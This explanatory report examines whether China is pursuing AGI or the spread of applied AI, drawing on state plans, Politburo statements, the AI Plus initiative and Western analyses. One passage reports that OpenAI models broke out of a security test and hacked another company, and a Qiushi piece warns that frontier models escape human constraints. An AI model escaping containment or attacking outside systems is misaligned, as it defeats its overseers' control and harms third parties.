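# Is China racing toward AGI or prioritizing the spread of applied AI?

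## What the question is and why a superintelligence ban turns on it

American politicians and technology executives often describe the United States and China, the two leading powers in artificial intelligence (AI), as rivals in a race. The stated goal is usually artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all intellectual tasks. Many specialists on China doubt that Beijing is pursuing AGI. They think the Chinese government cares mainly about spreading existing AI through factories, hospitals and public offices. The dispute bears on the current policy debate over whether Western countries could forbid the most powerful kinds of AI without giving the lead to China.

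The journalist Derek Thompson put questions about China to a dozen experts in September 2026, because one piece of reasoning kept coming up in conversations about AI safety. Thompson (2026), in *How China Thinks About AI*, lays it out in four steps, which run roughly as follows:

1. America must slow AI development before it builds something it cannot control.
2. America cannot slow down unless China does.
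3. China will not slow down.
4. So America cannot slow down.

Senior US officials worry that slowing AI development would let China get ahead. According to *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September 2026 that America could not have a moratorium on AI development without losing its edge to China, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also stressed staying ahead. Both spoke after Amodei (2026), the head of the American AI company Anthropic, had asked the industry to slow down in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The last part of that plan was coordination between democratic and authoritarian governments. Amodei takes the worry about China seriously too, and in an earlier interview with ChinaTalk, a publication on Chinese technology and policy, called the argument that China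 will jump ahead if America slows itself down "absolutely correct".

The American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, used the same reasoning to argue against a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best humans in essentially every field. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) quotes its warning that a moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China". The institute's example was Eddie Wu, chief executive of the Chinese technology company Alibaba, who had announced a roadmap to superintelligence and more than $53 billion in investment.

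### The step that depends on China

The conclusion follows if America cannot slow down alone and China will not slow down. Whether America can slow down alone depends on how much advantage a lead in AI gives. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) calls the most extreme estimate the dominance doctrine. Its adherents expect AI to take over AI research, so that a small lead grows until nobody can close it, and the leader to use that lead to build weapons that neutralise every rival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told Thompson that nuclear-security specialists find this idea hard to support. The disagreement is mostly about technology and war, so better knowledge of China would not settle it.

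The claim that "China will not slow down" is about what a particular government and particular companies want, and it is vague. China may well refuse to slow the use of AI in car plants and clinics, but that is no objection to a ban on superintelligence, which would leave the West free to use AI in the same ways. The claim is an objection to a ban only if it means that China would go on to build superintelligence after the West had stopped trying.

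How much that claim matters depends on which game one thinks the two countries are playing. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) lists what an advocate of racing has to believe: that AGI is feasible soon, that whoever controls it gains a decisive strategic advantage (enough superiority to dominate everyone else), that national security depends on who gets that advantage, and that some rival is already racing or probably will. The paper then assigns one country payoffs that only rank the outcomes, first as the advocates see them and then with the paper's own corrections.

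| Outcome for one country | Advocates' payoff | Corrected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 |
| It races alone | 4 | 3 |
| It holds back alone | 0 | 0 |

With the advocates' numbers, racing is best whatever the rival does, since 4 beats 3 and 2 beats 0. This is the standard prisoner's dilemma, in which China's aims don't matter because America should race even if China has stopped. The four-step argument differs slightly, because someone who holds that America cannot slow down *unless China does* implies that it could if China did.

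Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower the payoff for a mutual race because haste raises the risk of catastrophe, and the payoff for racing alone because they doubt that being first brings domination. A state then gains nothing by racing if its rival holds back, but it still does better to race if its rival races. The right policy therefore depends on what the rival will do, so evidence about China matters. Roussel and colleagues find a similar region, which they call Trust, in their own model. There, both states prefer a mutual pause to a mutual race, but each fears that the other will exploit its restraint.

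The corrected numbers need two qualifications. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum decline to say whether a country should race against a rival that is certain to race regardless, because human extinction may be much worse than losing. They also think that when one country races, its rival becomes more likely to race, so American conduct partly shapes China's aims.

### What a ban would forbid

The best-known call for a ban is the *Statement on Superintelligence*, released by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute on 22 October 2025. Its signatories want to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that the work will be safe and controllable, and strong public buy-in. Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) lists an odd coalition of early signatories, including the AI pioneer Hinton, the Duke and Duchess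 of Sussex, and Steve Bannon. More than 71,000 people have since signed. The organisers welcomed other AI, writing in the accompanying press release, *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, that AI tools could help solve pressing problems and let people flourish.

The signatories named no country, technical threshold or enforcer. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) offers a fuller design. It would cap the scale of AI training and outlaw research that leads toward superintelligence, while keeping today's safe applications available. The United States and China would lead the coalition jointly and rely on verification, because neither trusts the other. The paper concedes that the political will for such a treaty does not exist. The four-step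 argument is strongest against a ban that binds Western countries and leaves China out.

AGI is roughly human-level AI, below superintelligence, but writers draw the line between them in different places. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) defines AGI as performing most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent people, and suggests that superintelligence might be as far ahead of us as we are of frogs. Eddie Wu has described AGI as AI able to perform more than 80 percent of human capabilities, which Alibaba might achieve without building anything a ban would forbid. *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), a chapter of the annual report to Congress by the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, an advisory body, covers both levels with a single definition, in which AGI is "as good as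 or better than" humans in every cognitive domain and would also surpass the sharpest human minds at every task.

"China wants AGI" can mean very different things, partly because the Chinese phrase that officials use can also mean "general-purpose AI". In *Trump on superintelligence*, the blogger jacquesthibs (2026) reports an impression that Chinese AI companies are coming to believe in AGI but not in superintelligence. If that is right, they are aiming at something just short of what the Statement's signatories would prohibit.

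The step from AGI to superintelligence may be short, though. An AI that can do the work of AI researchers could help build its successor, which could then build a better one, a process known as recursive self-improvement. Rendall and colleagues think superintelligence might soon follow AGI in this way. Anyone who expects that will treat a Chinese AGI programme as a superintelligence programme, whatever its managers intend.

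The contrasting goal is diffusion, the spread of existing AI through industry, government and daily life. R. David Edelman, a former White House technology adviser, contrasted the US with China in *Are the US and China really in an AI “race”?* (2026), a podcast from the Washington think tank Brookings: "While we are looking for benchmarks, they are wiring the factory floor."

### Aims, ability and who "China" is

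A country with fewer giant computing clusters than America may want AGI but lack the chips for it, or it may have the chips and use them for something else. These two cases are hard to tell apart from outside. In early 2025, ChinaTalk published a dialogue on this problem between a Believer, who thinks China is racing to AGI, and a Skeptic. The Believer argues that Chinese firms would build clusters of 100,000 chips if American export controls let them get the chips. The Skeptic replies that China added more than a million AI chips in 2024 but scattered them across small clusters, many of them underused, which people who thought AGI was close would be unlikely to do.

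A Western ban on superintelligence would cede the lead to China only if China both wanted to continue and could. To judge whether it would want to, we need to know what Chinese leaders and companies would do if the West stopped. Their current conduct is indirect evidence of this, because the West has not stopped.

"China" is also shorthand for people who want different things. The party leadership under Xi Jinping sets priorities, ministries and local governments turn them into programmes, companies build the models, and investors decide which companies can afford to. ChinaTalk concluded that asking whether China is racing "assumes a monolith where none exists", and its examples support this. Liang Wenfeng, who founded the laboratory DeepSeek, has said its goal is AGI. China's industry ministry included AGI in a funding round alongside the Metaverse. The investor Allen Zhu Xiaohu dismissed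 AGI advocates as "delusional", then said a year later that DeepSeek was almost making him a believer.

Whose intentions matter depends on which scenario is the concern. A national sprint to AGI would need Xi and the ministries. Steady work on stronger models needs only a few well-funded companies and a government that leaves them alone. Beijing does not always do so. The search company Baidu showed its chatbot ERNIE in March 2023, then waited months for a licence to offer it to the general public.

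Racing to AGI is different from competing in AI. Nobody disputes that China competes. In 2017 its State Council, the country's cabinet, set a goal of making China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use "race" only for a contest with an end point, so they say there is no GDP race. By their definition, a country races to AGI when the main motive for its frontier AI work is to get there before anyone else. A country can compete fiercely, by subsidising chipmakers and exporting cheap models, without meeting that definition. Edelman thinks racing is more "baked into the dynamic" in China than in America, but in the same conversation describes American laboratories as chasing the prize and the Chinese government as chasing the application.

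### Where the American race story comes from

Paul Triolo recalls in The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* that in 2021 and 2022 Washington policymakers worried about the misuse of advanced AI in general. Their concern then narrowed to China, an authoritarian state that might abuse the technology and might benefit in some unspecified way from reaching AGI first. In October 2022 the United States imposed sweeping export controls to slow China down.

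In November 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission urged Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI, with multiyear contracts for AI, cloud and data-centre companies and a top defence-priority rating for the supplies. One of its members, Jacob Helberg, told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI" (Martina and Tong, 2024). The commission's chapter gives this claim little support. Its key findings on China cover AI for economic growth and for military uses such as unmanned systems and cognitive warfare, but do not mention AGI.

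Eight months later the Trump administration published its AI policy under the title "Winning the Race" (Ford, 2025, *White House Releases Artificial Intelligence Action Plan*). The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* opens with the claim that America is in a race for "global dominance in artificial intelligence", which is a different goal from the commission's. The plan's aims include the most powerful models, but also wide adoption at home, more electricity and data centres, and allies who buy American. Much of that is the diffusion agenda that people usually attribute to Beijing. When American officials warn about losing the race, they could therefore mean either goal.

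### Two theses and the evidence for them

According to the race thesis, China is heading for AGI as fast as its circumstances allow. Xi described AI in 2018 as a force that would reshape international politics, and the founders of leading laboratories name AGI as their goal. On this view, a shortage of chips explains why the effort looks smaller than America's. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics, who admits to being an outlier, told Thompson that Chinese firms take AGI and recursive self-improvement more seriously than most people believe. The thesis can hold without a state-run sprint today, as long as China would probably start one, or let its companies carry on, once an American halt gave it the opening.

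According to the diffusion thesis, Chinese leaders want AI throughout the economy and do not organise policy around AGI. Kyle Chan, a China specialist at Brookings, calls the country "AI-pilled but not AGI-pilled", meaning that it is convinced AI is transformative but is not moved by the prospect of a machine that can do everything. Sheehan describes Xi as seeing AI as an enabler for a huge number of industries. On this view, the state has no single AGI project concentrating money and chips because it does not want one. Rendall and colleagues lean this way, but say only that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence.

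The race thesis may be true of some founders and the diffusion thesis of most ministers. Either may also go out of date. Thompson reports that experts who once felt sure China was not pursuing AGI have become less sure, partly because of a leaked transcript from May 2026 in which Liang told investors he was devoted to building it.

China holds no open hearings on its AI rules, so scholars have to infer intent from public messaging and successive revisions of those rules, as *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) notes. Their evidence includes state plans, leaders' speeches and the party press, along with the programmes and budgets that follow from them. They can also draw on what laboratories publish, what the founders tell investors, capital spending, the number and placement of chips, the gap between Chinese and American models, and how fast the state has mobilised before.

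These kinds of evidence are not equally reliable. Speakers tailor public statements to their audience, as when a vice-premier reassures foreigners or a founder seeks investment. Spending is harder to fake, but it rarely has only one explanation. ChinaTalk's Skeptic points out that a $47 billion state semiconductor fund makes sense on economic or military grounds, even if AGI is not a goal. In early 2025, ChinaTalk judged that the Skeptic had the stronger case, but said it would change its mind if the government or major investors pooled resources on a radical scale while their public tone shifted.

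## What Chinese leaders and state plans say about AGI

Chinese officials write about AGI using the phrase *tongyong rengong zhineng* (通用人工智能). *Rengong zhineng* means "artificial intelligence" and *tongyong* means "general" or "for general use", so the whole phrase can mean a machine with something like human general intelligence, or just AI that can do more than one kind of job. In *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), an issue of its newsletter AI Safety in China, the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI accepts both "artificial general intelligence" and "general artificial intelligence" as translations, and warns that the Chinese phrase does not necessarily carry the connotations of the English "AGI".

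Party writers have used *tongyong rengong zhineng* in both senses. In 2023 a writer in the People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, used it for AI that can handle many tasks, as opposed to specialised AI. In 2026 OpenAI admitted that its models had broken out of a security test and hacked another company. Zhong Yan (2026) responded with *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* ("Who takes the blame if AI escapes control?"), a commentary on the website of the Party's theory journal *Qiushi*. Zhong reported Elon Musk's view that AI may slip out of human hands once somebody achieves *tongyong rengong zhineng*. In that context the phrase must mean something more powerful than AI that can handle many tasks.

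Chinese has separate terms for superintelligence (*chaoji rengong zhineng*) and AGI (*tongyong rengong zhineng*). *为何全球关注超级人工智能* ("Why the world is watching superintelligence"; Peng and Zeng, 2026), published in the People's Daily, treats superintelligence as a separate subject from AGI, which people talk about with enthusiasm. So a state plan that mentions *tongyong rengong zhineng* refers, at least by its wording, to something short of what a superintelligence ban would forbid.

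### The disputed line of 2017

The fullest case that Beijing has been pursuing AGI all along is *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy*, published by the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank that studies Chinese party documents. It traces the ambition to the State Council's New Generation AI Development Plan of July 2017, which includes a research subject that Jamestown translates as "data-driven general artificial intelligence mathematical models and theory". The plan's Chinese term for "general artificial intelligence" is *tongyong rengong zhineng*.

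Critics reject the inference. In a 2026 forum thread, *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*, one commenter cites an article arguing, as its title puts it, that the 2017 plan "did not include a goal of building AGI". The commenter is persuaded by the article's case for translating the Chinese term as "general-purpose artificial intelligence".

The critics are more convincing here. The line names a topic in mathematics, and a state can fund theory without committing to build anything. The Chinese grammar also leaves it unclear whether "general" modifies "intelligence" or "models". Jamestown's other quotation from the plan, about AI with "strong generalization capabilities", is even weaker evidence of an AGI goal. Engineers use "generalisation" for a model's ability to handle data it did not meet in training, which is as desirable in a face-recognition system as in an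 AGI. The same article later says that Chinese policy in 2017 and 2018 did not use the term *tongyong rengong zhineng*, which is hard to reconcile with the line it quoted earlier.

English readers depend on translations of these statements and plans, whose wording can change. DigiChina's *China’s ‘New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan’* (2017), a full English version from a Stanford project, first had "Next Generation" in its title, which the editors corrected to "New Generation" a year later. That correction was harmless, but translating a term as "AGI" rather than "general-purpose AI" can make a research topic look like a national goal.

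### What the Politburo has said

In October 2018 Xi Jinping led a study session on AI for the Politburo, the Party's top leadership body. He called AI a "key strategic lever" for winning the initiative in global technological competition and urged scientists to venture into its uncharted zones. The Jamestown Foundation acknowledges that Xi did not use the term AGI but thinks the speech presupposed the ambition to develop it. The speech is also consistent with many other ambitions, and state funding at the time suggests different priorities. The Skeptic in ChinaTalk's staged debate lists the priorities of those years as facial recognition, surveillance, autonomous driving and industrial automation, and notes that the national AI "megaproject" came to only $300 million, divided among dozens of small research projects.

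In April 2023, a few months after ChatGPT appeared, a Politburo meeting stressed the "development of artificial general intelligence" and the need for an innovation ecosystem around it. According to ChinaTalk, China's top leaders had never used the term before. Chinese party media usually clarify big announcements afterwards, and a couple of months later the People's Daily article referred directly to the meeting. It distinguished specialised AI from general-purpose AI and put the latter in its "early stages". ChinaTalk's Skeptic takes this as proof that the leaders meant only language models. The Believer answers that almost all the talk in AI in spring 2023 was about AGI, so the leaders must have discussed human-level machines too.

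The gloss is better evidence than the Believer's point because it is a text, while the Believer is guessing about a conversation. But it proves less than the Skeptic wants. If the author thought general-purpose AI was in its early stages when ChatGPT already existed, they must have expected something well beyond ChatGPT later.

The Jamestown Foundation leaves out this meeting, which produced the clearest statement from the central leadership in the period. Its account skips from 2018 to April 2025, when the foundation says Xi made his next major intervention.

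Lower-ranking officials used the term AGI for modest goals. According to ChinaTalk, the AGI projects in the funding round where the industry ministry listed AGI alongside the Metaverse were to set up data centres with 1,024 GPUs, the chips used to train AI, by 2025. American companies were building clusters of 100,000, about a hundred times as many. China added a million or more of these chips in 2024, so a shortage can't explain such a small target. The ministry seems to have seen AGI as one of several promising technologies, along with humanoid robots and brain-computer interfaces.

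By early 2025, senior figures were speaking about AI in different ways. Gao Wen, a laboratory director who had once briefed Xi on AI, wrote in the People's Daily that the world was in a "transitional phase from weak AI to strong AI", and that AI was the "strategic commanding height in great power competition". Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang, who leads the Party's Central Science and Technology Commission, said that China would not "blindly follow trends or engage in unrestrained international competition". ChinaTalk's Believer dismisses Ding's remark as diplomacy meant to calm Washington, and that may be right. But Gao, as an adviser with a laboratory to fund, also had an interest in stressing AI's importance.

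In April 2025 Xi led a Politburo study session on AI, the second of only two counted in *准确把握人工智能发展前沿与竞争格局* ("Accurately grasping the frontier and competitive landscape of AI"; Yu, 2026), written by the head of a state research academy for information technology. Xi told the Politburo to "seize the decisive opportunity and win the advantage". He also asked for advances in basic theory, for AI hardware and software that China controls itself, and for companies to lead in joining AI research to industry. The session came soon after the success of DeepSeek's R1 model, and the Jamestown Foundation saw it as a "tacit endorsement" of AGI as something within reach. None of the passages it quotes contains the term, and the speech is also consistent with wanting China to own its whole supply of AI technology while having no opinion about AGI.

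### Cities and provinces

Local governments have used the phrase *tongyong rengong zhineng* far more freely. The strongest example is the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, founded in 2020 with support from the city and the ministries of science and education, in partnership with Peking and Tsinghua universities. The institute, directed by Song-Chun Zhu, a computer-vision scientist who returned from the University of California, Los Angeles, aims to build "general intelligent agents" with core human cognitive abilities. Here the phrase plainly means AGI or something near it, and public money has supported the work since before ChatGPT.

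In May 2023, weeks after the Politburo meeting, Beijing's city government published measures to promote the field. Officials promised to pool computing power from several cloud providers, open up training data, fund research on large-model algorithms and build platforms for testing general AI. They also promised to explore "new paths toward AGI" through brain-inspired systems and embodied ones, meaning AI that senses and acts in the physical world. The Jamestown Foundation calls this the first systematic local policy to treat AGI as an achievable objective. The applications listed in the measures were government, medicine, finance and self-driving cars.

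Other places took up the label with less scientific research behind it. Anhui, an inland province with a three-year action plan for general AI, co-hosted a national competition in December 2023 that drew more than 300 project teams. Winners could get financing, promotion and in some cases subsidies worth millions of dollars if they set up in the province. The same month, Inner Mongolia held a contest for more than 120 companies in a city that wants to attract data centres. Both contests had "innovation application" in their titles. They look like ordinary Chinese regional development, with provinces competing for firms by promoting whatever Beijing has just praised.

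Shanghai's April 2025 notice was more about research. Officials divided general AI into embodied, scientific, spatial, group and brain-inspired intelligence. An AI that does science or cooperates in groups might be a step toward human-level AI or just a useful product.

ChinaTalk's two debaters interpret the local programmes in opposite ways. The Believer sees governments pooling chips and data and exploring causal reasoning and brain-like designs as well as language models. The Skeptic points to the detailed provisions, which cover healthcare, public services and traffic. Both describe the same documents accurately. China does have a few institutions, especially in Beijing, that work explicitly on AGI with state support. This matters for the question of a ban because they would still be there if the West stopped developing AGI.

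### One clause in the Five-Year Plan

China published its 15th Five-Year Plan, for 2026 to 2030, in March 2026. These plans shape budgets, regulation and officials' incentives for years, so their wording carries more weight than that of a ministry's funding call. The plan mentions AI 30 times in about 140 pages. One sentence encourages innovation in multimodal AI (models that handle images and sound as well as text), agents, embodied intelligence and swarm intelligence, and ends with a call to explore development paths for *tongyong rengong zhineng*.

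AI Safety in China calls the clause the plan's "most novel addition", since the phrase had not appeared in a major national policy document since the Politburo's brief mention in 2023. Its analysts also call the clause deliberately cautious, because "exploring" sets no date and doesn't imply confidence in any one route. They think the plan as a whole leans toward applying AI, whereas the previous plan treated AI mainly as a field of frontier science.

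Other readers attached less importance to the clause. The person who started the forum thread had found little about it in English, and cited as an example an article by the research firm Trivium China, which presented the plan's AI content as part of the digital-economy agenda. The poster thought the plan's drafters probably did not understand the term, because they gave only half a sentence to what the poster considered the most important invention in history.

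That last judgement seems too quick, because the drafters also call for developing general-purpose (*tongyong*) large models and industry-specific ones in parallel. If *tongyong rengong zhineng* meant only general-purpose models such as DeepSeek's, the drafters would have been telling China to look for a path to something it had already built and that they had named separately. The natural reading is that the phrase refers to something that does not exist yet. This is evidence against the strong sceptical thesis that Chinese officials only ever use the phrase to mean general-purpose AI.

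The plan's distinction between general large models and AGI also weakens a key step in the Jamestown Foundation's case. In June 2025 the industry ministry told its units to coordinate general large models with industry-specific ones, and Jamestown took this as a sign that AGI had entered "the operating system of national industrial strategy".

Much of the national plan's language on AI repeats the AI Plus document of August 2025 almost word for word, but the AGI clause does not, so it appears to be a deliberate addition. It may have come from a lower level of government. In 2023 the city of Beijing promised to explore "new paths" to AGI, and the national plan uses nearly the same words. Beijing's officials and scientists had also spent six years building institutes around AGI. If the clause did originate there, it is weak evidence of what Xi wants.

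### How party writers have explained AI since

In the months after the plan, Party media mostly described AI as a tool. *人工智能越强，我们越需要什么* ("The stronger AI gets, what do we need more?"), a 2026 article in 红旗文稿, another Party theory magazine, begins from the Five-Year Plan and argues that the AI people really want is a system that extends human abilities, not another "mind" independent of humans. It warns that myths about AI as a quasi-subject could lead to strategic misjudgement. It also admits that China still depends on others for advanced training chips, and expresses hope that the shortage will push Chinese engineers off the Western path of piling up computing power and electricity. The writer may be presenting a constraint as an advantage.

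The title of a July *Qiushi* commentary by Wen Ping (2026), *让技术永远成为人的工具* ("Let technology always remain a human tool"), states the doctrine. Two days later Xi opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai and compared AI to a fine horse that should run both fast and steadily. 求是网's *让人工智能这匹千里马既跑得快又跑得稳* (2026), the *Qiushi* website's commentary on the speech, lists home-grown innovation, industrial strength, and places to apply the technology as the requirements for running fast, and does not include AGI among them. In August Meng (2026), in *驾驭好人工智能这匹千里马* ("Riding the fine horse of AI well"), wrote in the People's Daily that people should judge AI by how many real problems it solves for how many people, and not only by the size of the models or the power of the computers.

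None of these writers wanted to stop developing AI. Zhong Yan wrote that some experts put the chance of losing control of AI at 10 to 20 percent, but concluded that refusing to develop it is never the answer. State media have also published a more cautious view of superintelligence in particular. China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (February 2026) presented English extracts from the People's Daily interview with Zeng Yi, a scientist at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, under the subtitle "Better slow than sorry". The editors introduced the extracts with the open letter that asks for a temporary prohibition on superintelligence. The subtitle shows that a state newspaper can print the case for slowing down, though it is not policy.

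### The "intelligence explosion" in *Qiushi*

In *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to meet the real challenges of global AI governance"), published in *Qiushi* on 16 November 2026, Qing Yuan (2026) wrote that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. Qing added that during an "intelligence explosion" (*zhineng baofa*), AI might develop goals at odds with human expectations and might even threaten human survival. According to jacquesthibs, Matt Sheehan calls this the strongest language on existential risk in an outlet this authoritative.

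The translation is again debatable, as some Chinese readers take *zhineng baofa* more loosely to mean a "burst" of intelligence, which could be only rapid progress. The rest of the article supports "intelligence explosion". Qing Yuan also describes advanced agents that show signs of continuing self-evolution, with limits that ordinary tests can't predict. This is close to recursive self-improvement, which is what English speakers usually mean by an intelligence explosion.

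So at least one writer for the Party's main theory journal takes such AI seriously as a possibility, and the editors were willing to print the article. In early 2025, ChinaTalk's Skeptic joked that nobody in the leadership compound was "feeling the AGI". That is harder to say now, although a signed article does not show what the leaders themselves think.

The article contains nothing about wanting to build such a system or when one might arrive, and the phrase *tongyong rengong zhineng* does not appear in it. The warning is a single sentence at the end of a paragraph that first covers deepfakes, attacks on power and water systems, and autonomous weapons. It is there to show that no country can handle these risks alone. Qing Yuan proposes the familiar remedies of better safety technology, room for industry to experiment, red lines that nobody may cross, and cooperation that begins with uncontroversial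 subjects such as climate warnings and disaster relief, but does not call for a slowdown. Xi met President Trump in Shenzhen three days after publication, with AI on the agenda, so the article may also have been meant for foreign readers. jacquesthibs notes that some may read it as the journal's own view and not a change of policy.

Other official statements make it look unlikely that China has settled on a new line. In September, *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026), a column in Singapore's The Straits Times, reported that China had rebuffed Silicon Valley's warnings of human extinction as "fearmongering". Two weeks after the *Qiushi* piece, the People's Daily published an article on AI safety by Zhang (2026), *加快构建安全可控的人工智能发展体系* ("Speeding up a safe and controllable system of AI development"). Zhang, who heads a provincial academy of social sciences, listed systems that run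 out of control among the risks and quoted Xi's demand that AI always stay under human control, but did not mention the intelligence explosion. This is only one article, but the People's Daily took up the new phrase within a couple of months of the Politburo's AGI remark in 2023, and nothing comparable has happened yet with "intelligence explosion".

### Which reading the documents support

The Jamestown Foundation argues that AGI is a "top-priority project" for Beijing, which has combined it with deployment so that spreading AI and advancing the frontier support each other. ChinaTalk, Concordia AI and Kyle Chan think the state cares about AI in general and puts applications first. The documents should read differently depending on which view is right.

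If AGI were a top priority, we would expect officials to name it in their most important documents, commit to it in firm language, set dates, and fund ministries to achieve it. The rank of the documents that mention AGI supports Jamestown's view. The term first appeared as a research topic in a specialised plan, then in a Politburo statement, and then in the Five-Year Plan. Sceptics who expected it to fade after 2023 were wrong.

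The wording of the state plans favours those who doubt that China is racing toward AGI. The Five-Year Plan's verb for AGI is "explore". Jamestown's main evidence for a race is the AI Plus document of August 2025, which sets goals for 2027, 2030 and 2035, but AI Safety in China's account implies that this document never mentions AGI. Jamestown links it to AGI by calling its agents and foundation models "AGI-adjacent" and its programme "applied AGI". Those terms are broad enough to cover any country that uses chatbots in its ministries.

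The Jamestown thesis is weakest on follow-up. Its article predicted more prescriptive targets for computing power, model capability and the use of agents. It was at least partly right about agents, since the premier's report of March 2026 called for their faster adoption. But AI Safety in China's survey of that month's documents mentions no target for model capability. The head of the planning commission instead said that AI-related industries should produce more than 10 trillion yuan by 2030. The plan is only nine months old, and ministries may yet write programmes to carry out its AGI clause. So far the programmes with AGI in their names are mostly local, and the one national funding round on record aimed at 1,024 chips.

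Jamestown's idea of fusion is harder to test because it predicts nearly the same conduct as the sceptics' view. A government that wanted only useful AI would also pay for frontier models, chips and basic research. Jamestown's argument is most persuasive if the Chinese idea of AGI differs from the American one. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, whom Thompson quotes, finds that Chinese scientists tend to expect human-level AI to grow out of contact with the physical world, while Americans expect software that rewrites itself. State documents have the same slant. Beijing's city government looked to embodied and brain-inspired systems, Shanghai listed five kinds of general AI, and the Five-Year Plan mentions robots and swarms in the same sentence as AGI. If Jamestown is right, a robot in a car plant is both an application and an experiment on the way to AGI.

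*China's Advanced AI Research*, an earlier paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, treats AGI as a possible but not especially probable result of China's work, and suggests that advances may take forms that laypeople would not recognise as intelligence. Western observers who count only giant computing clusters could therefore underestimate what China is trying to do. A route to AGI through robots and factories is also likely to be slow, because machines can learn from the physical world only as fast as events happen in it. That would give a West that had stopped short of superintelligence more time to notice.

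## How the AI Plus initiative works

The AI chapters of the 15th Five-Year Plan contain one clause on AGI and several pages on AI Plus, the State Council's programme for putting AI to use in every sector. A sector's name follows the plus sign, so "AI + manufacturing" means AI in factories. The slogan first appeared in the premier's annual government work report in 2024, according to the state broadcaster China Media Group. Premiers use that report to announce priorities, and ministries work out the details afterwards.

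The State Council set out the details in August 2025 in its *Opinions on Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025). In Chinese administration, "opinions" are guidance that lower levels of government must act on. The document covers six fields: science and technology, industry, consumption, people's livelihoods, governance and global cooperation. The State Council also promised support in eight areas: models, data, computing power, application development, open-source software, talent, regulation and security. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the economic planning agency, wrote the document and coordinates the work.

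The Five-Year Plan of March 2026 then incorporated the programme. In Euclera's English translation, the plan gives AI Plus its own box with the same six headings and includes the goal to "seize strategic advantages in AI industrial applications". The plan's AI chapters omit the Opinions' best-known percentages.

### What the 70 and 90 percent count

The State Council set goals for three dates.

| Year | Penetration of new-generation smart devices and AI agents | Other goals |
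|---|---|---|
| 2027 | Above 70 percent | Broad and deep integration of AI with the six fields; fast growth in the core industries of the "intelligent economy"; a much larger role for AI in public governance; a better system for open cooperation |
| 2030 | Above 90 percent | AI supports high-quality development throughout; the intelligent economy is a major source of growth |
| 2035 | No figure | China has fully entered a new stage of intelligent economy and society |

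The percentages apply to devices and agents. The devices include connected cars, AI phones and computers, robots, smart-home products and wearables. An agent is software that carries out tasks with some independence. The 2027 target therefore does not mean that AI will take over 70 percent of China's economy.

It is unclear what the 70 percent is a share of. In *China's Big AI Diffusion Plan is Here. Will it Work?*, Sheehan describes asking several people, some of them Chinese with legal or policy backgrounds, whether the target covers the six fields or the whole economy. Their answers differed, and most added that the text is unclear. The newsletter Geopolitechs took the target to mean that more than 70 percent of people in China would use these products daily. It also translates the target as covering devices, agents "and other applications", which could include almost any software. The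 United States Studies Centre, a research centre in Sydney, found no guidance on how to measure penetration.

In May 2026 China Electronics News reported that several ministries had introduced national standards that define AI devices, grade them and set out how to test them. The standards make it possible to count the devices, but it is still unclear what total to divide the count by. If phones and cars are included, ordinary replacement purchases could take China much of the way to the 70 percent target without changing how factories work.

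In *China's next five-year bet on AI*, an article for the Berlin think tank MERICS, Rebecca Arcesati treats the numerical targets as signals to party officials and companies about where to direct their efforts. Sheehan agrees, and thinks the targets are nearly impossible to meet if taken literally.

### From Beijing to the factory

The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) and seven other bodies turned the goal of spreading agents through industry into targets for factories in *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative* (2026). By 2027, they want manufacturers to make deep use of three to five general-purpose large models, with specialised models for every industrial sector. They also want 1,000 high-level industrial agents, 100 high-quality datasets, 500 typical applications and 1,000 benchmark enterprises. The appendices cover specific tasks,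 such as predicting the strength of cement clinker and automating welding in shipyards.

At this level, the target changes from a percentage to a set of counts. A ministry can show that it has 1,000 agents, whether or not factories use them much, but nobody knows how to show that agents have reached 70 percent penetration.

MIIT encourages local governments to give companies "compute vouchers" and "model vouchers", which lower the cost of developing and using AI. Chongqing, a large municipality in the south-west, has written its own five-year plan for AI, which includes industry-specific agents, according to Xinhua's *China's AI evolving fast from pilot to application* (2026). China also has more than 30 national pilot bases, which are shared sites where companies can test an application before they pay to install it. In Jinan, in the eastern province of Shandong, the company Inspur Yunzhou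 is building one for AI in industrial software, which will run 20 demonstration projects for others to copy. MIIT added a plan for the software industry in October 2026. Its targets for 2028 are 100 flagship agent applications and AI development platforms in more than 20,000 large software companies, according to ChinaTechNews' *National 'AI Plus Software' Blueprint Promoted as China's State Council Accelerates Integration* (2026).

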